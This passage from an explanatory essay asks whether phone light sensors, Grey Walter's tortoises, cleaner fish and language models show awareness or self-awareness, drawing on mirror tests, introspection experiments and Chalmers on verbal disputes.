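| Having a model of one's body | A baby allows for weights on its wrists | A stored position for the sensor under the screen |
| Recognising oneself | A toddler uses a mirror to find a sticker on its forehead | Nothing on an ordinary phone |
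| Monitoring one's own states | Someone notices that they are getting angry | Battery level and temperature |
| Thinking of oneself as a continuing individual | Someone regrets a promise they made last year | Saved settings, but no thoughts about them |

The order is only rough. Rochat's highest level, which children reach at about four or five, is awareness of how one appears to other people. Machines also needn't acquire the abilities in the order that children do. A phone, for example, monitors its battery but can't recognise itself.

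### Subtracting the screen's light

According to the sensor manufacturer ams, phone designers wanted to remove the border around the screen, which is where the light sensor usually went. The company therefore developed a sensor that works behind the display. Such a sensor receives light from the room through the screen, together with light from the pixels just above it:

reading = room light + screen light.

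To find the room light, the phone needs an estimate of the screen light. In *Method And Device For Estimating Ambient Light*, a patent application from ams, Sin, Kelly and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the screen's colours in the dark during manufacture and storing the results. In their example, the sensor detects 75 units of red, 75 of green and 50 of blue. The screen should account for 50, 50 and 25 of these, which leaves 25 of each colour, so the room light is white. A program that knew only the screen's overall brightness might subtract 40 from every colour, leaving 35, 35 and 10, and mistake the white light for yellow.

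Android-based code that the e Foundation hosts for some OnePlus phones does the subtraction in lux. At most once a second, it copies a square of 128 by 128 pixels around the sensor's position and averages their colours. It then calculates

screen light = (wW + rR + gG + bB) × brightness / maximum brightness + bias.

Here w is the part of the average colour that red, green and blue have in common, and r, g and b are what remains of each. The capital letters are the lux that a fully white, red, green or blue screen adds at maximum brightness. The bias is a fixed correction.

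Suppose the average colour is pale pink, with red at 80 percent and green and blue at 60 percent. Then w is 0.6, r is 0.2, and g and b are zero. If we assume that a white screen adds 40 lux and a red one 12, that the brightness is at half its maximum, and that the bias is zero, the screen contributes

(0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 12) × ½ = 13.2 lux.

A reading of 33.2 lux therefore means that the room supplies 20.

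*Ambient light sensor*, a US patent from 2023, describes another method, which estimates the screen's light from its flicker instead of from the image being displayed. A display flickers slightly each time it refreshes, often 60 times a second. The processor measures the size of this ripple in the sensor's signal and uses a table to look up how much screen light usually goes with it. If the average reading is 50 lux and the table gives 30 for the screen, subtracting leaves 20 lux from the room.

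### How brains remove their own effects

The OnePlus code uses the phone's own output to predict what the sensor will receive. Brains seem to do something similar with movement. When someone looks to the right, the image on the retina slides to the left, but the room doesn't appear to move. If they press gently on the side of one eye through the lid, the scene does appear to jump.

In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt explained this by proposing that the brain keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict the effect on the senses. In simplified form,

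outside movement = sensed movement − predicted movement.

If the eyes turn 10 degrees to the right, the image on the retina moves 10 degrees to the left. The brain uses a copy of the command that moved the eyes to predict this shift. The predicted and actual shifts match, so the room looks still. If a finger pushes the eye by 3 degrees, there is no command to copy, so the brain predicts no shift and the room seems to move by the full 3 degrees.

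The same idea may explain why people can't easily tickle themselves. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people move a robot that stroked their palms. When the researchers delayed the stroke by a fraction of a second, so that it no longer matched the prediction, it felt more ticklish.

A family of African fish offers an even closer parallel to the phone. These fish find their way with weak electric pulses, which also stimulate their own electric sensors. In 1981 Curtis Bell showed that the fish's brain learns what effect to expect and cancels it. When he paired an artificial stimulus with the fish's command to produce a pulse, cells in the brain gradually stopped responding to the stimulus. When he then removed it, they responded for a while as if to its opposite, because the brain was still subtracting the effect it had learned to expect. A phone whose table is set at the factory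 can't relearn it this way.

### Self-awareness or calibration

Rochat calls the newborn's ability implicit because babies show it through their behavior, not by thinking about themselves. By that standard, a phone that subtracts its own screen's light from its sensor's reading has a small part of the same ability.

One objection is that the phone has only corrected a measurement. If an engineer put the sensor behind a neighbouring phone's screen and sent the program that phone's pixels and brightness, the same code could subtract that screen's light, given the right calibration figures. The program contains nothing that distinguishes the phone's own screen from another phone's.

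The philosopher John Perry used a story to illustrate what is missing. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. His belief that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess had been about himself all along, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he thought, "It's me." The phone has information about a screen that happens to be its own, but it has no equivalent of that thought.

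One step in the OnePlus code even confuses the screen's light with the room's. In low light, the sensor's reading is sometimes far below the program's estimate of the light from the screen alone. The program then replaces the reading with that estimate because, according to a comment in the code, the sensor is "just reporting bad values". This may keep the brightness stable, but it would be odd for a system that understood which light came from the screen and which from the room.

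A defender can reply that the electric fish presumably has no thought like Perry's either. Its brain predicts the fish's own signal from the fish's own commands and subtracts it, without needing to label the signal "mine". If this is enough for self-awareness in the fish, it is also enough in the phone, and the phone's subtraction is both calibration and the weakest kind of self-awareness. Anyone who thinks self-awareness requires a thought about oneself should deny that either has it.

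The phone's model of its body is also limited. The program stores the sensor's position under the screen, and another Android setting in the e Foundation's files allows for a finger regularly passing over the sensor. Sudden, much darker readings go into a separate store, and the phone acts on them only if enough arrive in a row. An engineer worked out where the fingers would go, so the phone didn't detect anything about its own shape.

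Some robots model their own bodies. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that moved its joints, measured how its body tilted, and searched for a model of its structure that fitted the results. After they removed part of one leg, the robot revised the model and used it to find a new way to walk.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

When a phone fails to subtract its own light, it can end up responding to itself. In the bug report *Auto brigthness goes crazy when the status bar is in light color*, a OnePlus user describes a phone in a dim room whose brightness rose almost to its maximum whenever the strip at the top of the screen turned white. The user blamed positive feedback, in which the screen's light raises the reading and the higher reading brightens the screen. If each extra lux in the reading makes the screen add another half lux, an error of 10 lux grows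 to

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 lux.

If each extra lux makes the screen add a full lux or more, the brightness keeps rising until it reaches its limit. Another user, in *a52q with latest e-1.15-t-20230917331436-dev-a52q*, reported that a phone's brightness rose and fell rapidly in the dark without settling, and suspected the same cause.

Nobody would take these faults as evidence of self-awareness, but around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that similar behaviour by one of his robots would count as evidence in an animal. Walter worked at a research institute in Bristol and built the robots at home with his wife, Vivian. He wanted to find out whether a few parts, connected in enough ways, could produce complicated behaviour. He called the robots tortoises and named the first two Elmer and Elsie.

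Each tortoise had three wheels, a touch switch under its shell, and a photocell that always faced the way the front wheel pointed. The photocell's signal went through two valves, the glass amplifying tubes that came before transistors. Each valve controlled a relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet. Moderate light affected only the second relay, because its signal needed both stages of amplification. Bright light also affected the first.

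Walter had added a small pilot lamp at the front to show when the steering motor was running. In Walter (1953), *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, which uses his mock-Latin name for the species, he explains that the lamp was in series with the first relay and that the second relay short-circuited it on closing. The tortoise therefore had three main ways of behaving:

| Light at the photocell | Steering motor | Driving motor | Pilot lamp |
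|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Full speed, so the photocell scans the room | Half speed | On |
| Moderate | Stopped | Full speed, roughly towards the light | Off |
| Bright | Half speed, so the tortoise veers away | Full speed | On |

In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflected light reached the photocell and closed the second relay, which put the lamp out. With the photocell in the dark, the relay opened and the lamp came on again. As the cycle repeated, the lamp flickered and the motors switched back and forth, which Walter compared to the jigging of "a clumsy Narcissus".

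In a 1953 passage that *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reproduces, he wrote that in an animal this "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". His reason was that the tortoise behaved this way only in response to its own reflection. Two tortoises that met face to face also switched each other's lamps on and off, but in a different pattern, and eventually backed away from each other. His institute's typed description of the machines suggests that recognising oneself may depend on perceiving one's effect on the surroundings.

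That is a reasonable idea, and it fits Rochat's account of babies, who learn about their bodies from the perfect match between the movements they feel and the ones they see. But no part of the tortoise's circuit registered the flicker or compared it with the lamp's switching, so the tortoise didn't perceive its own effect and lacked even the weakest kind of self-awareness. An observer could tell from the flicker that the tortoise was facing a mirror, but the tortoise couldn't use that information. The flicker Walter offered as evidence of self-recognition occurred because the circuit treated the tortoise's own lamp like any other light. If he had built it to subtract the lamp's light, as a phone subtracts its screen's, it would not have responded to its reflection.

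The tortoises may not have performed the dance as well as Walter claimed, either. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland examined a photograph of Elsie at a mirror. She was carrying a candle so that the camera could record her path, and the candle was much brighter than the lamp. He thinks she was probably approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing off. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* cites a remark, heard during a visit to a Bristol laboratory with replica tortoises, that the team there had been unable to reproduce the dance satisfactorily.

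### The mark test

Gallup wanted stronger evidence than an animal's odd behaviour in front of a mirror. In 1970 he placed a mirror outside the cages of four young chimpanzees for ten days. At first they treated their reflections as other chimpanzees, threatening and calling to them. After a few days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth.

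He then anaesthetised them and painted a red, odourless dye above one eye and on the opposite ear. When they woke up, he watched them without the mirror and recorded only one touch of a marked spot. When he put the mirror back, the count rose to between four and ten, and some of the chimpanzees looked at or sniffed their fingers afterwards. Two marked chimpanzees that had never used a mirror showed no interest in the dye. Macaques failed the test even though they had spent longer with a mirror.

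The period without the mirror matters because it shows that the animals couldn't feel or smell the dye. Only an animal that connects the image with its own body has a reason to touch its own eyebrow after seeing a red one in the mirror. Human children usually start to do this at about 18 months. Rochat points out that this is also roughly when they begin to talk about themselves as distinct from other people.

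### Fish that pass

The test became much more controversial when the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger fish, seemed to pass it. In 2019 Masanori Kohda's team reported in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* that wrasses with a coloured mark under the throat scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after seeing themselves in a mirror. The team argued that the scraping wasn't a fixed reaction to parasites, because wrasses bite parasites they see on other fish, so a wrasse that took its reflection for another fish should have bitten the mirror.

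The primatologist Frans de Waal was not convinced. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, he noted that fish can't touch themselves as apes do, so it is generous to count scraping as inspecting a mark. The wrasses also swam upside down and made other unusual movements in front of the mirror up to 400 times a day, which may or may not have been a way of testing the reflection. He preferred to treat self-awareness as a matter of degree. Gallup and other critics also objected that the first study had tested only a few fish, that the injected mark might have itched, and that a fish that saw a parasite on what looked like a neighbour might have scraped itself as a precaution.

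Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tried to answer these doubts. All 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark, but only with a mirror present. They didn't scrape when they saw another fish with the same mark, which counts against the idea that they scrape as a precaution. When the researchers injected the mark deeper, fish scraped even without a mirror, so irritation can cause scraping, but it doesn't explain the main result. Blue and green marks had no effect. Supporters think this is because only brown marks look like parasites, which are worth removing. A sceptic could say that the test works in this species only when it triggers a response the fish already has.

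In the 2023 study *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all 10 fish passed the mark test. They scraped their throats an average of 2.85 times an hour when they had both a mark and a mirror, and never before that. The study also used photographs. According to the review *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, wrasses that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers alike, but after passing the mark test they attacked their own picture much less. Their response to composite pictures depended on the face, not the body. A photograph doesn't move with the fish, so they must have remembered something about how they look. This is the best evidence so far that the wrasse does more than notice an image moving in time with its body.

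### What a pass establishes

Passing the test shows that an animal can use an image to find something on its own body. This requires a model of its body and some way of connecting that model with the image. Passing doesn't show that the animal thinks about its past, knows its own moods or wonders what others think of it. It also doesn't show that the animal has experience, though people who already believe it has experience may reasonably take a pass as a clue about what that experience is like.

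Training can also produce something like a pass on the mirror test. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck at blue dots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find dots on the wall behind them. They then put a dot on each pigeon's breast, where a bib hid it from direct view. The pigeons pecked towards the dot when they had a mirror but hardly ever without one. The researchers concluded that training could explain the behaviour without any idea of a self. Gallup's chimpanzees hadn't received this training, so that explanation doesn't obviously apply to them.

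Engineers can build the same abilities into a robot. In 2021 Matej Hoffmann and colleagues programmed a small humanoid robot called Nao to pass the mirror test. A neural network learned to reconstruct pictures of the robot's normal face. When someone stuck a mark on the face, the network reconstructed the picture without it, and comparing the two pictures showed where the mark was. The robot then moved its hand there, using a learned table that matched places on the face to arm positions. However, the team built the program on the assumption that the face in the mirror was the robot's own, which is what the test is supposed to reveal.

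An app could identify a phone's own reflection by flashing the screen in a random sequence of 20 steps, each either bright or dark, while the front camera records any phone in view. A reflection would match all 20 steps, while an independent random sequence would have a (½)²⁰ chance of matching, or about one in a million. The app could then check the matching phone for a sticker and report that the phone's own case had one. It would pass a version of the mark test, although its only representation of itself would be a label for whatever flashes in time with the screen. It would fail with a photograph of the phone, whereas the wrasses seem to recognise themselves in photographs.

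Failing the mark test also proves little. Dogs pay more attention to smells than to marks, and an animal may see a mark and not care about it. In 2011 Tanya Broesch, Rochat and colleagues reported that only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years touched the mark. Most of the others stood still and stared at their reflections, probably because they didn't know what the adult in charge expected them to do, rather than because they lacked self-awareness.

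### Language models that report on themselves

Monitoring one's own states requires a different kind of test, which researchers have recently tried on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first recorded a model's internal activity pattern for a particular concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time and made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Sometimes it reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its text, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised another model's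 detection rate from under 1 percent to about 40 percent by first giving it accurate information about how such introspection could work. False reports rose by less than one percentage point.

The main rival explanation is that an injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this bias by asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no" and didn't find it. But Ely Hahami and colleagues found that it fully explained a smaller model's "yes" answers, though the model could still often pick out which of ten sentences they had tampered with. *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, 2026) suggests that the models it tested could detect that something unusual had happened without reliably identifying what it was, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". This is a form of self-monitoring,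 but it is more like a car's warning light than a person noticing their own thoughts. Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show whether the model experiences anything.

### Awareness of the world without self-awareness, and the reverse

A one-year-old can follow a rolling ball, recognise her father and crawl around a chair, but ignore a sticker on her forehead when she looks in a mirror. If self-awareness means recognising oneself, she is aware of the world without being self-aware. Adults can also stop being aware of themselves for a while, as in Rochat's example of someone absorbed in a film.

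The reverse happens in lucid dreams, when people know they are dreaming but may notice almost nothing of the bedroom around them. Some can remember who they are and carry out a plan they made before falling asleep, such as moving their eyes in an agreed pattern to signal to a researcher.

The weakest kind of self-awareness, telling one's own effects from outside events, can't be fully separated from awareness of the world, because a system has to register both to tell them apart. But if self-awareness means monitoring one's own states, a phone can have either without the other. The bare auto-brightness controller adjusts the screen to the light in the room and keeps no record of the phone's condition. A phone in a drawer with its light sensor off registers nothing about the light in the room, but it still tracks its battery charge.

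## How much of the disagreement is about words

One person could call a phone self-aware because it tracks its battery charge, and another could deny that it is, without disagreeing about anything the phone does. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. It disappears once both people replace the disputed word with what they mean by it.

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) takes its first example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping it between them. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel keeps its front towards him.

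### Banning the disputed word

People often can't define the words they argue about, so Chalmers suggests a test that doesn't need definitions. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a part of the original dispute on which they still disagree. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that part instead. If they find nothing, it was probably verbal. For example, astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet already agree about its size and orbit, so without the word "planet" they have little to argue about except how to use the word. Chalmers allows an exception to the test, which matters for disputes about experience.

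If each side has a definition of "aware", two numbered words can replace it. Let "aware₁" mean functional awareness and "aware₂" mean having an experience. An engineer who calls the phone aware of the light means only that it is aware₁. Seth denies that any current phone is aware₂ but has no reason to deny that it is aware₁, so he and the engineer do not disagree.

Whether the disagreement is about words depends on who is arguing. Someone who accepts Chalmers's 1996 speculation about thermostats and says that the phone is aware₂ disagrees with Seth about the phone itself.

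The dispute between McCarthy and Searle is partly about words. Without saying that a thermostat is aware or that it knows or believes anything, both can say that it responds to temperature and that people predict what it will do by talking as if it had beliefs. They still disagree about whether the thermostat itself can be wrong about the room's temperature, or whether only the people who use it can be.

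Some researchers avoid the problem by defining their terms. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2025) defines "experiential awareness" as the ability to identify a here and now, which includes telling the present from the past and referring to oneself in a model of the present. The paper takes no position on whether this involves feeling. The auto-brightness controller stores the times of its readings, so it can tell new readings from old, but it has no model of the present that includes itself. A reader who skipped the definition could easily take the term to mean aware₂.

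### Perception and self-awareness without the words

The disagreement over "The sensor perceives the light" is harder to attribute to word use. Without the words "perceives", "sees" and "represents", Burge, Millikan and Artiga could still agree that a thumb over the sensor lowers the reading, that the sensor can't distinguish a thumb from a dark room, and that the controller eventually dims the screen either way. But they would disagree about whether explaining these facts requires the idea of error.

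Chalmers recommends that philosophers stop asking what something like perception really is, and instead list the jobs they want the concept to do and find out which property does each one. Burge wants to explain how vision succeeds and fails, and constancy does that job. Artiga wants to explain how ants remove their dead, which requires only a signal with a function and something that responds to it. Philosophers can keep both properties and give them different names. The light sensor lacks constancy, but it has the property Artiga uses if functions that come from engineers count.

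This doesn't settle whether Burge is right that talk of representation adds nothing to the explanation of a simple system. When a thumb covers the sensor, we can say that the reading stayed below the threshold long enough for the controller to dim the screen, or that the controller mistook the thumb for darkness. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but only the second treats the dimming as a mistake. Engineers need the idea of a mistake to explain why they wrote code to ignore fingers. Searle would answer that the mistake exists only in relation to what the engineers wanted.

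Burge and Artiga therefore disagree about which distinction explains more, and their disagreement may be hard to put in simpler terms. Chalmers notes that many philosophical disputes come down to what explains what, and suggests that explanation may be too basic a concept to restate. For people who think all perception is conscious, the remaining disagreement is about experience instead.

The disagreement over whether the sensor is self-aware is mostly about words. Both sides can accept that some phones subtract their own screen's light from the reading, and that no phone has a thought like Perry's "It's me" in the supermarket. They then disagree only about whether to call the subtraction self-awareness. Avoiding the word would settle less about the cleaner wrasse. Researchers would still disagree about why the fish scrapes its throat, because they can't inspect what produces its behavior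 the way an engineer can read a phone's source code.

The table gives each position's answers to four plain questions about the auto-brightness controller. Some answers are inferred from a position whose author never discussed such a device.

| Position | Does it tell light from dark? | Does it use the result? | Can it be wrong about the room? | Is there anything it is like to be it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
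| McCarthy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No claim |
| Dennett | Yes | Yes | Barely, because its states are hardly about light | Nothing to ask beyond what it does |
| Searle | Yes | Yes | Only in relation to its users' purposes | No |
| Burge | Yes | Yes | No | A separate question |
| Millikan's approach | Yes | Yes | No, only about the light on the screen | A separate question |
| Chalmers in 1996 | Yes | Yes | A separate question | Possibly |
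| Integrated information theory | Yes | Yes | A separate question | Not the program, but perhaps tiny circuits in the chip |
| Global workspace theory | Yes | Yes | A separate question | No |
| Seth | Yes | Yes | A separate question | No |

Everyone agrees on the answers to the first two questions, the only ones that matter for functional awareness. The real disagreements are about error and experience.

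### What people say about a robot

Philosophers often assume that everyone understands what they mean by experience, even people who have never heard the term. Sytsma and Machery (2010), in *Two conceptions of subjective experience*, tested this by asking people about a simple robot called Jimmy. In one story, Jimmy picked out a red box from boxes of different colours and moved it to a door. In another, the red box gave him an electric shock, and he didn't try to move it again. Other participants read the same stories about a human student. Each participant rated either whether the character saw red or whether he felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

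Of the 671 people who completed the online survey, the analysis included 603. The 372 "philosophers" had some graduate training in philosophy or had at least begun a degree in it, and the other 231 had not. These were the average ratings:

| Group | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain | Student saw red | Student felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| Philosophers | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |

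Sytsma and Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether a robot saw red and whether it felt pain. Philosophers usually treat both as examples of experience, and on average they said the robot did neither. Non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red but didn't feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't group mental states by whether there is something it is like to have them.

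They first suggested that people group states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. In a later experiment, people were fairly willing to say that the robot smelled isoamyl acetate (5.31), a chemical most of them didn't know, but were unsure about bananas (4.11) and vomit (4.15). Sytsma now thinks instead that people regard colours as properties of objects and pains as properties of bodies, so they believe a robot can see red but not feel pain.

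The main objection is that "saw red" is ambiguous. Non-philosophers may have meant only that the robot detected the colour, in which case they and the philosophers were answering different questions. Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols offered people several descriptions and let them choose all that seemed right. Sytsma reports in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* that only 7 of 25 people (28 percent) chose "Jimmy saw green" when they could also choose "detected", "located" and "identified".

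But only 57 percent said that the human student saw green, and only half said that he detected it, which suggests a problem with the questions. Sytsma repeated the experiment with more people, and 42 percent said the robot saw the colour. The figure rose to just over half when he changed "saw blue" to "saw the blue box", to match the other options. It rose further when he put "saw" first, and a clear majority chose it when he removed "detected". This last result is weaker evidence because "detected" was the most obvious alternative to "saw", but people could still choose "identified" or "located" to describe what the robot had done.

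*Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) reports that a project repeating 40 studies in experimental philosophy again found non-philosophers more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir, 2019) extended the study across cultures and found the same pattern when people were asked whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". But Sytsma and Machery had warned in 2010 that "experience" usually means something different in everyday English, such as a frightening encounter with a bear, so the new wording may not have made the question any clearer.

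Wyrwa doesn't dispute that people answer this way, but he argues that the answers don't show whether they have the philosophers' concept, because nobody has found a way to draw attention to experience without also teaching the concept. He also thinks researchers would need to test many more kinds of mental state. Until they do, the study is better evidence about how people use "see" than about what they understand by experience. It gives us reason not to assume that someone who says "my phone can see it's dark" is claiming that the phone has experiences.

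### Whether the question about experience is a real one

Suppose two people agree about every current, threshold and line of code in a phone, but only one of them says the phone is conscious of the light. If we ban the word "conscious", they can still argue about whether the phone has experience. If we also ban "experience", "feels" and "what it is like", they can't state their disagreement at all, so by the rule so far it was verbal.

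Chalmers makes an exception for a few "bedrock" concepts, which he thinks are so basic that we can't put disputes about them in simpler terms. His candidates include experience and the moral "ought". If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement, but that wouldn't make the disagreement verbal.

Chalmers allows that a few words may be bedrock, meaning that a dispute involving them can be real even if it can't be restated in more basic terms. He makes this exception rarely, because otherwise anyone losing an argument could claim it. If two people agree on everything else about an object but disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". To argue that experience is different, he points to arguments that a complete physical description leaves something out. For example, a scientist who had never seen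 red could know all the physics and biology of colour vision, yet seem to learn something new on seeing a tomato. He admits that he has no foolproof test for bedrock words and that these arguments haven't convinced everyone. Dennett thinks that once we know what a system can discriminate and report, and how it can think about its own states, there is nothing more to ask about its consciousness.

Illusionists agree with Chalmers that the concept of experience doesn't fit into a purely physical world, but they hold that the world is purely physical and that experience doesn't exist. They say it only seems to people that they have it. On this view, the light sensor has no experience because nothing does. It still differs from a person, because a person's brain produces the conviction of having experiences, and nothing in the controller does anything similar.

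The usual objection to illusionism is that someone who seems to themselves to be in pain is already in pain. Illusionists reply that "seeming" here is a kind of judgement, not another feeling. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, accepts that experience must be an illusion if everything is physical, but he denies that everything is physical. He also worries that a purely physical illusionism leaves people with no rational basis for what they are inclined to think about their own consciousness.

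In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, Brown and Papineau think that the dispute between illusionists and physicalists who believe in experience is verbal. Both sides hold that the world is entirely physical. They disagree only about whether something has to be non-physical to count as "conscious", and Brown and Papineau argue that the way people have used the word doesn't settle this.

Brown and Papineau compare the word "conscious" with words from earlier science. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and when they found no such fluid, they concluded that caloric did not exist. Astronomers once thought that stars were fixed to rotating spheres, but they kept the word "star" after finding that there were no spheres. Brown and Papineau argue that either group could have made the opposite choice. Scientists could have kept "caloric" as a name for the energy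 of moving particles, because nobody had needed to decide whether being a fluid was part of its meaning. If Brown and Papineau are right about "conscious", we could keep the word for some physical state of the brain, and the sensor would be conscious only if it shared that state. Or we could drop the word, and neither the sensor nor its owner would be conscious.

In his 2002 book *Thinking about Consciousness*, Papineau also argued that words for experience are vague. In people, what pain does and the brain tissue that does it always occur together, so the word "pain" has never had to refer to one rather than the other. A silicon copy of a person would have something that does what pain does but not the brain tissue, and there might be no fact about whether the copy felt pain. But vague words still have clear cases. "Bald" is vague, yet a man with a full head of hair is definitely not bald.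 The photodiode has neither the tissue nor anything that works like pain, so vagueness alone doesn't make it a borderline case.

In *Consciousness Semanticism*, Anthis (2022) argues that people ask whether something is conscious as if the question had a precise answer, but define consciousness with vague phrases such as "what it is like". He holds that a property exists only if someone who knew everything relevant could determine whether, and to what degree, each thing has it. The usual definitions of consciousness don't allow this, so he concludes that consciousness as people usually understand it doesn't exist. On his view, asking whether the light sensor is conscious is like asking whether it is "impressive". Someone has to define the term precisely before we can answer by examining the sensor.

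By that standard baldness doesn't exist either, although plenty of people are bald. Anthis could reply that people search for a hidden fact about whether something is conscious, but not about whether a borderline man is bald. But Chalmers can say that "what it is like" only points people to something they already have. Someone who has just burned a hand doesn't need a precise definition to know that it hurts. Anthis's argument is more persuasive about the light sensor, because we can't point to anything in the sensor that way. But if "what it is like" picks out something definite in people, it makes sense to ask whether the sensor has it too, even if nobody can find out.

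One can adopt Anthis's practice without accepting his conclusion. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* suggests replacing "consciousness" with more precise words but doesn't deny that consciousness exists.

### What depends on the choice of word

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) says that people usually think a merely verbal dispute should end. But some words affect how people behave. Chalmers gives the example of "torture". Two officials might agree on exactly what happened to a prisoner and still have good reason to argue about whether to call it torture, because the answer affects what others think and do about it.

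"Aware" has less force, but people still associate it with moral concern. Someone might argue that we owe some consideration to anything that is aware, that the phone is aware of the light, and that we therefore owe some consideration to the phone. The mistake is that the first claim is plausible for aware₂, while the second is true of aware₁. Neither sense makes both claims plausible unless one already believes that the phone has experiences.

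Many people think experience matters morally mainly because it can be pleasant or unpleasant. On that view, something that has experience still might not matter morally. According to integrated information theory, a photodiode with a feedback loop would have an experience roughly like "this rather than not this". Nothing in that description suggests the experience could be good or bad for the photodiode, so it is unclear how anyone could help or harm it.

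In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that if the mind is entirely physical, experience is probably not especially important morally, although much of animal ethics assumes that it is. Moral concern would then need another basis, perhaps having desires that others can satisfy or frustrate. That would still give us little reason for moral concern about the phone. McCarthy attributed to his thermostat the goal that the room should be OK, but he did so to describe its behaviour, and few people would feel obliged to satisfy that goal for the thermostat's sake.

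The opposite mistake is also possible and could do more harm. A biologist who says that a fish is aware of a hook may mean only that it detects the hook and avoids it. That doesn't show whether the hook hurts the fish. A listener who knows that the biologist is using "aware" in this functional sense could still wrongly conclude that there is no pain to worry about.

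## Tests that would tell the definitions apart

Each definition of awareness or perception has its own experiment, and a system can pass one and fail another. A claim such as "the fish is aware of the hook" or "the phone is aware of the light" is much easier to check once people agree on which experiment would support it.

### One test for each definition

To test for detection, researchers switch between two light levels in random order and check whether they can guess the level better than chance from some state of the system. The photodiode passes, and so does a solar calculator whose display fades in the dark. A pass shows that the state carries information about the light, but not that the system uses that information.

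To test for constancy, researchers change the lighting and keep the surface the same. They also have to change the surface while keeping the signal the same, as with the white paper in the office and the grey paper by the window, because a broken sensor stuck at one value would pass the first test. A system that passes both has separated the surface from the light. Burge considers that most of what perception requires, but Adams and Maher would call it a more complicated response.

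Access requires a system to be able to put the same reading to new uses. A person asked to hum whenever a lamp dims can do so at once. The auto-brightness controller can't use its light level for a new job until an engineer writes the code. An AI assistant with permission to read the sensor might pass this test. A user could put the phone in the fridge and ask the assistant to find out whether the light goes off when the door shuts. A pass would show that the reading was available for a new use, but not that the phone contains a subject.

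The closest test for higher-order theories is whether a system is more confident when it is more accurate. To test theories based on integrated activity, researchers stimulate the brain directly and measure how complex its response is. In a sixth test, researchers look for a flexible kind of learning that some biologists treat as a sign of experience.

In the table, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from how the system works.

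| Test | Photodiode | Auto-brightness controller | Honeybee | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells two lights apart | Yes (M) | Yes, if a threshold lies between them (I) | Yes (M) | Yes (M) |
| Recognises a surface in changed light | No (I) | No (I) | Mostly, by colour (M) | Mostly (M) |
| Puts a signal to new uses | No (I) | No (I) | Yes, after training (M) | Yes (M) |
| Is more confident when right | Gives no confidence (I) | Gives no confidence (I) | Avoids hard choices (M), perhaps from uncertainty (I) | Yes, imperfectly (M) |
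| Responds in a complex way to a magnetic pulse | No valid test | No valid test | No valid test | Yes, when awake (M) |
| Learns in an open-ended way | No (I) | No (I) | Several parts (M), the whole (I) | Several parts (M), the whole (I) |

Bees do surprisingly well on these tests. In 1988 Annette Werner, Randolf Menzel and Christian Wehrhahn trained bees to visit one patch in a multicoloured display, and the bees still mostly chose it when the colour of the light changed. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly into whichever arm of a maze matched the colour at the entrance, and the bees applied the same rule to striped patterns.

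The evidence on confidence is harder to interpret. In 2013 Clint Perry and Andrew Barron gave bees a visual choice, rewarded right answers with sugar, punished wrong ones with a bitter liquid, and let the bees leave without choosing. The bees left more often when the choice was hard. Perry and Barron acknowledged that the bees may have sensed their own uncertainty, or may have learned that certain patterns often led to the bitter liquid.

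### Measuring confidence with meta-d′

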